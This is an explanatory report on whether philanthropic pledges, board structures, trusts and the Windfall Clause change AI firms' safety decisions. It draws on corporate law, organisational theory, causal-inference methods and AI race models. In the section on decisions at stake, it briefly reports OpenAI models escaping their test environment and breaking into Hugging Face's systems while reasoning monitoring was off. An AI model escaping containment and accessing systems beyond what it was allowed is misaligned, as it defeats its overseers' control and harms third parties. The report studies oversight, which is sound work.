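# How philanthropic pledges and governance proposals change the behaviour of AI firms

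## What are these pledges and reforms, and which decisions could they change?

People who found, fund and criticise artificial intelligence companies have tried to steer them through pledges and changes in governance. Pledges are public promises to give away money, profits or shares. Governance changes alter who holds power inside the company, for example by letting a charity or a group of trustees choose the board of directors. The main cases are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, where trustees with no financial stake can elect most of the board. Supporters hope that these measures will make a firm take more care with a dangerous technology. But the people who make a promise may break it, or keep it to the letter without changing any of the firm's decisions.

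An AI company might finish training a model and then find in a safety test that it gives more help with cyberattacks than the company's own policy allows. If engineers want two months to add safeguards and a competitor plans to launch in three weeks, who can order the delay?

OpenAI has a safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards a dangerous capability requires. Under it, a staff advisory group assesses the risk and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a stand-in decides, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, can overrule that decision and halt the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that its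 requests for more data had held up other models, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), a review by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. When and why the committee stepped in is not public.

Anthropic's arrangements are less clear on this point. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to refer such a decision to the board. If there is none, ordinary company law applies.

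### Shareholders, directors and officers

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both Delaware corporations, like many large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove a director with or without cause. Shareholders also vote on a few large transactions, such as most mergers, but have no general say over products. The board of directors manages the company or oversees those who do. It hires and fires the chief executive and the other senior officers, who run the company from day to day.

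An officer therefore makes the release decision because the board has delegated it, and the board can take it back or give it to a committee of directors. But it is hard for directors to know when they should. The law allows them to rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, as any board must, so they will often learn of a failed test from the same people whose launch they would be delaying.

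Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for their benefit rather than the directors' own. *The Delaware Way*, an official guide from the State of Delaware, describes its two parts, loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty forbids directors from putting their own interests first. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and courts normally find a breach of it only where directors were grossly negligent. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflicting interest and act carefully and in good faith.

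The board of an ordinary company can delay the model if it believes that a disaster would cost shareholders more than two months of lost sales. It may not delay for the public's sake while accepting that shareholders will be worse off in the long run, because directors may consider other people's interests only as a means of benefiting shareholders.

A shareholder's voting power need not match their financial stake. A company's charter, its founding legal document, can create several classes of shares with different rights. One class may carry ten votes a share and another none. A class may also elect its own directors, and then only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic has issued its trustees shares that elect a board majority but carry no claim on profits. OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that lets it choose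 the company's directors. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell its entire financial stake and keep that power. A founder can likewise give away a fortune in shares and still control the company, provided that the votes sit in a different class.

### Four legal forms

An ordinary corporation exists, in law, for its shareholders. The other three forms that matter here loosen that rule by different amounts.

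A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose shareholders elect the board unless the charter provides otherwise. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Courts have said little about what these duties require. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, and *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, by the law firm Weil, reports that nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs now trade on public markets or plan to.

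The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions protect directors generously. A director satisfies the duty to balance if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Cook, applied that test in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, urgently needed cash. Two of its lenders, who already held about a quarter of the stock, offered $20 million on terms that would raise their holding to nearly 85%. Shareholders with more than half of the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of independent directors approved the deal without one.

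Cook dismissed the shareholders' suit. They had argued that nothing in the record showed the committee balancing any interests. Cook replied that they had to plead facts showing a failure to balance, and that they had never asked for the company's books. Cook also held that the directors of a PBC, unlike those of an ordinary company, have no duty to get the best price when they sell control of it. A PBC's board may therefore delay the model's release at its shareholders' expense, or it may weigh the three interests and launch the model despite the failed test. A court would be very unlikely to intervene in either case.

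People harmed by a bad release also cannot sue to enforce the balance, because the directors owe them no duty under the statute. Only shareholders can sue, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. OpenAI is not yet listed. *Our structure* values the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion as of October 2025, which puts the whole company at about $500 billion and a 2% holding at about $10 billion. A stock market listing would lower the threshold to $2 million.

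A nonprofit parent goes further, because it has no shareholders and its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. It can own a business and, if it holds the right class of shares, choose that business's directors. Here public officials do have standing to complain, because state attorneys general supervise charities and can take them to court if they stray from their purpose. The weak point is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, where, as the tax lawyer Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

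In a purpose trust, trustees look after property to further an aim, rather than for named people as in an ordinary trust. Delaware's statute, reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, makes such a trust valid even though it has no beneficiary. Business owners use the form to keep a company independent after they leave. The Oregon State Bar's *Stewardship Trusts* (2025) explains that it appeals to them because those who make the decisions do not profit personally when earnings rise. But without beneficiaries, nobody has a natural interest in suing careless trustees, so the trust's terms have to name someone who can. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design Anthropic's trust as the company's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company and certain long-standing groups of shareholders can enforce it, a list that does not include the public, whose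 benefit is the trust's purpose.

### The decisions at stake

The release date is the decision that most governance proposals have in view, and it suits them, since it comes up at a known moment and somebody has to sign it off. Four others matter at least as much:

- Whether to pause training or testing. OpenAI paused some of both in 2026 when a model named Astra came close to the company's "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks.
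- How much to spend on safety, in staff, computing power and monitoring.
- How much access to give outsiders, such as independent testers who examine a model before release.
- Which laws to lobby for or against, and how much money to put behind the effort.

Many of these choices never come before a board. In the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures. On June 27, the staff handling the problem linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' written reasoning was not running on those evaluations. It is not public whether the Safety and Security Committee knew any of this at the time. A veto over releases would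 not have helped, because nobody was proposing a release.

### Four routes to a decision

Someone who wants the firm to decide differently about the delayed model can try to change what the firm or its owners gain from launching, who makes the decision, what outsiders can see, or what the firm's reputation and industry norms require. Every pledge and reform in the debate uses at least one of these approaches.

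Profit pledges and share pledges reduce what firms, investors or owners stand to gain. The Windfall Clause, a proposal from outside the companies, would have a firm bind itself in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. From 2019 to 2025 OpenAI limited its investors' returns and assigned the excess to its nonprofit, a rule known as capped profit. In a share pledge, an owner promises to give stock away. All three rest on the idea that a person who will keep little of the next billion dollars has less reason to rush for it. The obvious objection is that people also want to have more to give. Taylor (2025), OpenAI's chair, presented this as a strength when announcing the 2025 restructuring in *Built to benefit everyone*. He wrote that the better the company does, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth and the more it can spend on philanthropy. A foundation in that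 position has a financial reason to dislike a two-month delay.

Board reforms change who decides without changing who receives the gains. They include special share classes, nonprofit parents, trusts and safety committees. These arrangements give someone control rights, which are legal powers to make or block decisions. Those powers are useful only if the holder hears about a failed test in time, understands it and is willing to face the anger of staff and investors. The last condition matters in practice, since OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days under pressure from both groups.

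An independent laboratory that tests a model cannot stop its launch, but regulators, customers and journalists can respond once the results are public. The effect of outside assessment therefore depends on who receives the information. A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more. OpenAI, however, has agreed to publish an annual report on its mission. A company can also quietly reduce outside access. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's older safety framework provides for third parties to evaluate its models, while a second framework, published in May 2026 to comply with new laws, says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input".

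Advisory bodies mostly rely on reputation. A council of experts can tell the chief executive to wait, and a chief executive who ignores it may face embarrassment or a resignation that makes the news. Public promises work in a similar way, even when no court would enforce them. A firm may lose employees or legislators' trust if it breaks a promise, and may shame its rivals into copying it if it keeps one. Donations are the hardest to classify because they work in different ways. A grant for safety research may shift what the field regards as normal practice, a gift to a watchdog pays for scrutiny, and a donor who receives a board seat in return gains some control.

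### Who controls which firm

In the table below, "control" means the power to choose most of the directors. The information is as of early December 2026, except for the voting figures for Alphabet and Meta, which date from 2025.

| Firm | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of the business |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect four of the seven directors; the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters |
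| Google DeepMind | Its owner, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes |
| Microsoft's AI unit | Microsoft's board, which a dispersed body of shareholders elects |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through 84% of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI |

Only the first two firms let a body with a public purpose choose directors. A delay at either firm still leaves four competitors whose boards depend on founders or ordinary investors.

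The ownership and control of these companies are also changing. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on November 19 with a record offering of $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI is preparing to list in 2027. SpaceX is negotiating a merger with Tesla, Musk's car company. Parekh (2026) estimates in *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* that the merger could leave Musk with about 74% of the combined votes.

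## How do organisations change, and how would one know that a pledge did it?

Firms with very different owners can adopt much the same policies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all published a safety framework of some kind, although their boards depend on different parties, including a charity, trustees, founders and ordinary investors. Organisational researchers have several theories of why firms adopt such policies and when the policies change what staff do. Four of these theories yield testable predictions about AI firms. They also offer other explanations when a firm behaves better after making a pledge, since a law, a supplier, the firm's own staff or a boycott might have caused the improvement.

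### Copying and ceremony

Organisations in the same line of work tend to become more alike. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) distinguishes three processes behind this. Under coercive pressure, an organisation conforms because a government or funder expects it to. In mimetic change, managers who are unsure what works copy an organisation that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry the same training and standards from one employer to the next.

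The two sociologists had watched consultants work at WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration cut its funding. As they recall in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, the station was under pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. It was also becoming more like other broadcasters as the industry became more professional and staff moved between companies.

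AI firms face all three pressures. OpenAI wrote its second safety framework to comply with new laws. Because nobody knows which safeguards are sufficient, every firm has a reason to copy the others. Researchers also move back and forth between a handful of employers.

An organisation may copy a policy without changing its daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many offices and rules because outsiders regard them as proper. For example, a company needs No Smoking signs to escape a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. But formal rules often get in the way of the work, so managers resort to decoupling, which means adopting a formal policy or structure while daily practice goes on as before. Meyer and Rowan wrote that managers do this by keeping goals vague, delegating to professionals, and avoiding data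 on results, as hospitals do when they try to ignore cure rates.

Decoupling is most likely where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. A buyer can inspect a car much more easily than an education. Customers of AI firms find out within days whether a model writes good code, but they cannot tell a careful safety programme from a lucky one until something goes wrong. One would therefore expect these firms to manage their models' abilities more closely than their safety. They need not be cynical to do so. Meyer and Rowan denied that such ceremony is fraudulent, since people who believe in a policy may work harder to make things come right informally. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse.

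The theory implies that AI firms' written safety policies will grow more alike while their practices stay as varied as before, and that firms will limit inspection. A researcher could test this by comparing how many releases firms delay, how much they spend on safety, and how many days they give outside testers with a new model. If these measures converged along with the documents, that would count against the theory.

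The part about inspectors is now being tested. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI committed to the same, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who has the power to stop an AI system. Decoupling will be a poor description of those two firms if evaluators see what the staff see and publish unflattering findings, but a good one if their access is reduced to what the firms choose to show them.

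Imitation also has limits. In *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, Beckert (2010) argued that the influence of DiMaggio and Powell's article had led to a one-sided picture of how institutions develop, although the two never claimed that organisations converge more than they diverge. The control of AI firms so far supports Beckert's view, since Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have not copied the public-purpose bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic.

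### Dependence on suppliers

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) argues that an organisation tends to comply with whoever controls a resource it cannot do without. This theory, called resource dependence, builds on the sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 account of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. Two organisations can each have power over the other, as *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) shows with General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors once depended on Fisher Body for car bodies, which no other company could supply in volume, and Fisher Body depended on General Motors as its main customer.

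Nienhüser (2008) explains in *Resource Dependence Theory* that a resource is critical if the organisation could not keep functioning without it, even if it costs little. Dependence also grows when few people control the resource and when they can allocate it as they please, according to AcaWiki's summary of *The external control of organizations*. Power therefore varies from one relationship to the next. Scott and Davis note in a textbook that the same organisation may be weak towards its suppliers and strong elsewhere.

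Managers try to reduce their firm's dependence on others. Davis and Cobb rank their tactics from least to most constraining: finding other suppliers, joining an association, forming an alliance, offering the other side a board seat and, at the extreme, merging with it. A firm that offers a board seat is "trading sovereignty for support". An AI company that puts a donor on its board likewise gives the donor a vote and in return gains a critic with a stake in its survival.

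An AI firm's critical resources are computing power, capital and a small number of researchers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate from the news site The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A charity that gives a few million dollars a year has nothing comparable to withhold. If resource dependence theory is right, a firm will abandon a safety promise that conflicts with the wishes of a supplier it cannot replace. A firm that repeatedly delayed launches over the objections of its main cloud provider would be a counterexample, though a weaker one if the provider had built data centres solely for that firm and depended on it just as much.

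The prediction has to concern actual release dates, because the theory is vague about how firms respond to pressure. Nienhüser notes that Pfeffer and Salancik describe firms both complying with a demand and evading it, for instance by creating the illusion that they have already met it. Pfeffer and Salancik don't systematically explain when a firm will do which, so the theory is hard to refute with press releases, which a firm could issue in either case.

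Scholars also disagree about how well the older evidence supports the theory. Nienhüser judges it well confirmed. Davis and Cobb are more doubtful about the original studies of mergers and shared directors, which used data on whole industries. A pattern across groups may not hold for their individual members. For example, American states with more immigrants once had higher literacy, although immigrants were on average less literate than natives. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) takes up a worry Pfeffer raised in his introduction to a later edition, that the theory was becoming little more than an appealing metaphor.

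### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) what customers and members do when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so more likely to complain. Hirschman had been puzzled by Nigeria's state railway, which kept performing badly even though lorries were taking its traffic. He argued that the most demanding customers, who would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries, and that their leaving did not hurt the managers because public money covered the lost revenue.

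Complaints from people who could never leave are also easy to ignore. People have the most influence when they could plausibly leave, would be missed, and have not yet left.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a case of each at Anthropic in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests Anthropic's methods for making models behave as intended, stayed but said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) behave as intended.

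If Hirschman is right, scattered resignations by safety staff should not change a firm's decisions and should leave fewer people inside to object to them. A joint threat to resign from many employees who are hard to replace should succeed far more often. His account would look wrong if firms regularly adopted the demands of individual employees who resigned, or if they could ignore a mass threat. Such threats need not favour caution. In November 2023, for example, pressure from OpenAI's staff helped to bring Sam Altman back.

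People who stay in an organisation to change it can also be ignored. Hirschman described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War became recognised dissenters within the American government. Colleagues knew in advance what they would say and discounted it. An AI company could treat an outspoken safety team the same way, and an outsider might well mistake the team's freedom to speak for influence.

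### Threats from campaigners

Campaigners often skip the legislature and the courts and threaten a company directly. David Baron, a political economist at Stanford, named this private politics in work published from 2001 onwards. In 1995, for example, Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy, German motorists boycotted Shell's petrol stations, and Shell dropped the plan even though the British government had approved it.

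Baron and Daniel Diermeier (2007) modelled such a campaign as a demand, a reward for meeting it and a threat of harm for refusing. In the simplest version, the firm concedes if that costs less than the expected harm plus the lost reward. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a model by two months would cost $200 million, a boycott would have a 30% chance of succeeding and would cost $500 million if it did, and the campaigners' praise would be worth $20 million. Refusing would cost $170 million, made up of $150 million in expected harm and $20 million in lost praise, so the firm would launch without the delay. If the boycott's chance of success rose to 40%, refusing would cost $220 million and the firm would wait.

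If private politics explains concessions by AI firms, the concessions should cluster when firms are most exposed to pressure, such as in the months before a stock market listing. They should cover what campaigners can observe and lapse once campaigners run out of money or interest. A firm that kept a costly concession for years after its critics had moved on would contradict this explanation. Critics who petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI's restructuring were using the law, so any success they had is weak evidence for private politics.

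Baron also pointed out that a firm may take the same responsible action out of conviction, for profit, or under threat, so someone who sees only the action cannot tell why the firm took it.

### What would have happened anyway

To credit a pledge with a decision, one has to know the counterfactual, or what the firm would have done without the pledge. Suppose a firm lets a new committee delay risky models, and the committee holds one back for eight weeks. If the chief executive would have waited six weeks anyway because the model kept crashing, the committee added only two weeks. Counting delays can also understate the committee's effect, because engineers who expect it to object may fix a dangerous model before the committee reviews it. The reform has then worked without causing a delay.

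Nobody can observe what a firm would have done without its pledge, so researchers have to infer the pledge's effect. One method is process tracing, which reconstructs a single decision from dated documents and testimony and checks each link in the proposed explanation. Some evidence provides what political scientists call a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to survive but gains little by passing. For example, if the launch date changed before the firm made its pledge, the pledge did not cause the change. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation when it is found, but its absence proves little. Minutes showing that the chief executive wanted to launch on Monday and the committee refused would come close to settling the matter.

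Anthropic's promise of access for evaluators shows how hard it is to identify what caused a change. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made the promise in an essay calling on the industry to slow down, only days after Coxon resigned. The timing is consistent with the resignation having pushed Anthropic to make the promise. But the escape of OpenAI's models that summer had already alarmed the industry, and Amodei may have been drafting the essay for weeks. Dated drafts would help to distinguish these explanations, but outsiders rarely see such documents unless a lawsuit discloses them. Musk's suit produced testimony about delays at OpenAI, though witnesses have reasons to present their own conduct well.

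A second method compares a firm that made a pledge with firms that did not. Suppose the pledging firm used to take four weeks from the end of testing to release and now takes eight, while its rivals went from four weeks to six. The firm slowed down by two weeks more than its rivals, and those two weeks are the estimated effect of the pledge. This is called a difference-in-differences estimate, and it assumes that without the pledge the firm would have slowed down by the same amount as its rivals.

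With so few firms, luck is hard to exclude. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic showed the largest gains in caution among the six leading companies. Six firms form 15 pairs, so chance would put this pair on top about 7% of the time. With one pledging firm instead of two, the figure would be 17%. Self-selection is a worse problem, because founders who accept constraints for the sake of safety probably already cared about it and might have been just as careful without them. If rivals copy a pledge that works, the difference between the firms disappears even though the pledge has had its greatest effect. The comparison also requires release timetables, which are mostly secret.

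Event studies use share prices instead. The researcher estimates how a share usually moves with the market and subtracts that from its movement on the day of an announcement:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and α is its average drift. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market falls by 1%, the share's expected return is −1.2%. If the share falls by 3% on the day of a pledge, the abnormal return is −1.8%, a loss of $18 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. A volatile technology share may stray that far from its expected return on an ordinary day, so the fall alone is not decisive evidence that the pledge caused it.

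The method is barely usable for the main cases. Anthropic's shares have traded for only a few weeks, and OpenAI's do not trade yet. Alphabet and Microsoft have so many other businesses that an AI pledge would hardly affect their share prices. Firms also choose when to announce a pledge and can pair it with good news, while a secret delay has no announcement date to study. Even without these problems, the method would measure only how investors expect profits to change. If the price does not move, investors may think the pledge is empty, may have already expected it, or may expect the financial benefits of caution to offset its costs.

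### What one delay is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to weigh a single observation. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any real firm. An observer thinks it equally likely that a company's safety committee is a real check or a ceremonial one. A real check, the observer assumes, would record at least one formal delay within a year with probability 0.8, and a ceremonial one with probability 0.3. The year passes and the company reports a delay. The probability that the check is real is now

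(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 73%

The result depends mostly on the 0.3 probability that a ceremonial committee would report a delay. Once outsiders start to treat delays as proof of good governance, a company has a reason to stage them. It can announce a launch date two weeks earlier than its engineers plan, then let the committee "delay" the model to the planned date. As staging gets easier, a ceremonial committee becomes more likely to report a delay, so a reported delay is weaker evidence that a committee has real power.

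| Chance that a ceremonial check records a delay | Probability that the check is real, after a delay | Probability that the check is real, after a year without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 57% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the observer has learned nothing. The conclusion also depends on the observer's starting point. Under the original assumptions, someone who gave the committee only a 20% chance of being real would move to 40% after a delay, and would still think the committee more likely to be ceremonial than real.

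A delay that loses the firm customers is better evidence because it is harder to fake. Suppose the committee holds a model back for two months while a competitor launches and takes customers. If a real check would do this in 40% of years and a ceremonial one in 5%, an observer who began at even odds would now put the probability that the check is real at 89%. It therefore helps to know how long a delay lasted, how much business the firm lost and who opposed it. The calculation doesn't show whether the pledge made the check real, since the committee may have real power because a law requires it.

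### A public test for claims of control

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test that anyone can apply without access to a company's files. They want AI companies to say publicly who inside can stop a system, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Each answer must contain four things:

- A named decision owner. This has to be a person with defined authority, whom others can question afterwards. A committee or a job title will not do.
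- The date on which the arrangement came into force or will do so.
- A number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- A stop that the company has used or has tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that it has done neither.

They would publish any reply that lacks one of these and label it a non-answer. The test is meant to detect decoupling, in which a committee can exist without influencing anything, and they cite Meyer and Rowan's article for the idea. A company risks little by answering, since its reply would reveal how it makes decisions but nothing about what its models can do. The test is also stricter than it looks. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee twice formally requested a delay would not pass, because it gives the number of requests but no dates or account of what each one changed.

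The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. It predicts that companies will game the numbers "from the day they matter". It advises against using the number of stops as a score, because many stops may mean either vigilant supervision or poor control earlier on, and favours counting decisions that changed after a challenge. Companies could use the launch-date trick to inflate that figure too. Naming one person as the owner may lead them to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. The owner also can't stop a problem they don't understand. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their models' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but its wider significance became clear only after an audit in July.

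Nobody yet has the job of judging the answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest an independent body for this, but leave setting it up to a later stage. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting the idea.

A company could pass the test in full and still have behaved the same way without its pledge. The paper also proposes that companies record each important decision before acting on it, together with any challenge and who made it, which would help show whether the pledge changed anything. If they also recorded the intended launch date before any challenge, a reader could compare the plan with what the company did.

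## Can a promise to give away enormous profits make an AI firm more careful?

The Windfall Clause, a contract to donate part of any extreme profit, is the best-developed pledge that would give an AI firm less to gain from cutting corners. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that firms sign it early, while such profits still look unlikely and the promise costs them little.

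### How much a firm would owe, and to whom

The amount a firm owes depends on its yearly profit before tax as a share of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrated this with four brackets that work like income tax brackets, where each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket.

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Share of that slice donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
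| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and a firm makes $3 trillion in profit, equal to 2.5% of that output. The firm owes nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $360 billion on the remaining $1.8 trillion. In total, it owes about $371 billion, or about 12% of its profit.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, Saudi Aramco was the only company that earned enough to leave the lowest bracket. They found no firm in history that had reached the 20% rate. The 1% bracket would bring in little money, but it would get a firm used to paying and make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant the promise seriously.

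The money would go to a separate body, the distributor, which would be the other party to the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three versions without choosing between them:

- A fund whose expert managers give grants to the projects that most improve welfare worldwide.
- A trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary.
- A fund that uses AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals.

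For the grant-making fund, they suggest giving an outside party the right to sue managers who stray from its purpose.

### Binding the managers who come later

The managers who signed the promise may have left the firm long before a windfall arrives. Their successors could not simply cancel it, because the distributor would have a contractual right to the money. Under an influential summary of American contract law, a promise to a charity is binding even if nobody has acted on it. California and New York require someone to have acted on it, but O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up the distributor would count.

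Shareholders might sue the directors for giving away the company's money. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company signed it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at $100 million. Zuckerberg later made more than $5.3 billion from the options, but that does not show that the grant was excessive in 2005.

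In the proposers' example, a firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. Discounted at 10% a year, its promise costs about $650 million today, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Delaware courts would normally give shareholders three years from the signing to object, and later payments under the contract do not restart that period.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a court might depart from precedent because the contract is so novel. They also accept that a firm with a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might defeat, bribe or threaten anyone who tried to collect.

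The low cost of signing also makes it doubtful that the clause would make anyone more careful. Its main purpose was to share gains, by compensating people who lose their jobs to automation and by limiting inequality, and a firm could do that after racing as fast as it liked. O'Keefe and colleagues responded to the worry that the clause would discourage innovation by writing that it should not seriously affect firms' present incentives, because a windfall is so unlikely. But if so, it can't do much to make firms careful now either. The clause can slow a race only once a firm is close enough to a windfall to consider the donation when deciding how fast to go.

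### When a smaller prize makes caution pay

Suppose an AI firm is deciding whether to skip a safety test. Skipping it would raise the firm's chance of winning a prize worth 1,000 units by 5 percentage points, an expected gain of 50. It would also add 40 units of expected loss that the firm bears itself, such as lawsuits and lost customers. The gain exceeds the loss, so the firm skips the test. If it had pledged to donate a quarter of the prize, its expected gain would fall to 37.5, less than the expected loss, and it would run the test.

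Any donation above 20% would have the same effect here, but the illustrative brackets would rarely require that much. A firm's profit would have to reach nearly 13% of world output before it gave away a quarter of the total.

The result also depends on the expected loss from a disaster staying at 40 units when the pledge shrinks the prize. Suppose instead that in a disaster the firm would lose only the prize, and that skipping the test makes a disaster 4 percentage points more likely. The expected loss is then 40 units without the pledge but only 30 with it. Skipping the test gains the firm 37.5 units under the pledge, which is more than the 30 it expects to lose, so it skips the test.

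The pledge can also fail because the firm is generous. A firm that values money in the recipients' hands as much as its own still sees a prize of 1,000 units, so it compares 50 with 40 and skips the test. Even a less generous firm gains by skipping the test if it values a donated unit at more than a fifth of a unit that it keeps.

Some founders may also want power more than money. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares out profits but leaves control of the technology in private hands. If coming first brings the firm influence worth another 200 units, which it doesn't have to donate, it gains 47.5 units by skipping the test and will therefore skip it.

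The example so far assumes that only one firm has signed. If its rival signs too, losing becomes less bad. For a firm that values money going to the recipients as much as its own, its own pledge changes nothing, but if the rival wins, 250 units now go to causes the firm cares about. Winning is then better than losing by 750 units instead of 1,000. The gain from skipping the test falls to 37.5 units, so the firm now runs it.

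### A race in which every firm signs

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier model of an AI race and works out what happens when every competitor signs it.

In the model, each firm has a capability score, which measures how fast it could develop powerful AI if it ignored safety. Each firm chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so a firm's final score is its capability score minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest final score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. If a disaster happens, every firm gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing to another firm. An enmity of 0.5 means that a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster.

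Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the rival can overtake it by choosing just under 0.3. The rival will do so, because its expected payoff is almost 0.3 if it wins this way and 0.25 if it loses. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.4. The rival would then have to go down to 0.2 to draw level, and would get 0.2 whether it won or lost, so it gains nothing by overtaking. At the leader's safety level of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

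A windfall clause commits whoever wins to donate a fixed share of the prize. Bova and colleagues measure what firms think of the recipients by "donation enmity". It is 0 if a firm likes a donation as much as winning the prize itself, and 1 if it finds a donation as bad as a disaster. The clause changes the firms' choices as if it had lowered their enmity towards each other:

effective enmity = enmity × (1 − share donated) ÷ (1 − share donated × donation enmity)

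With a donation enmity of 0.2, the example of the two firms works out as follows.

| Share donated | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 12% | 56% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both firms do better with any of these clauses than with none, because the prize is more likely to survive. The leader does best with the smallest donation that removes the danger, about 65% here. Under the illustrative brackets, the firm with $3 trillion in profit would give only 12%, which hardly helps.

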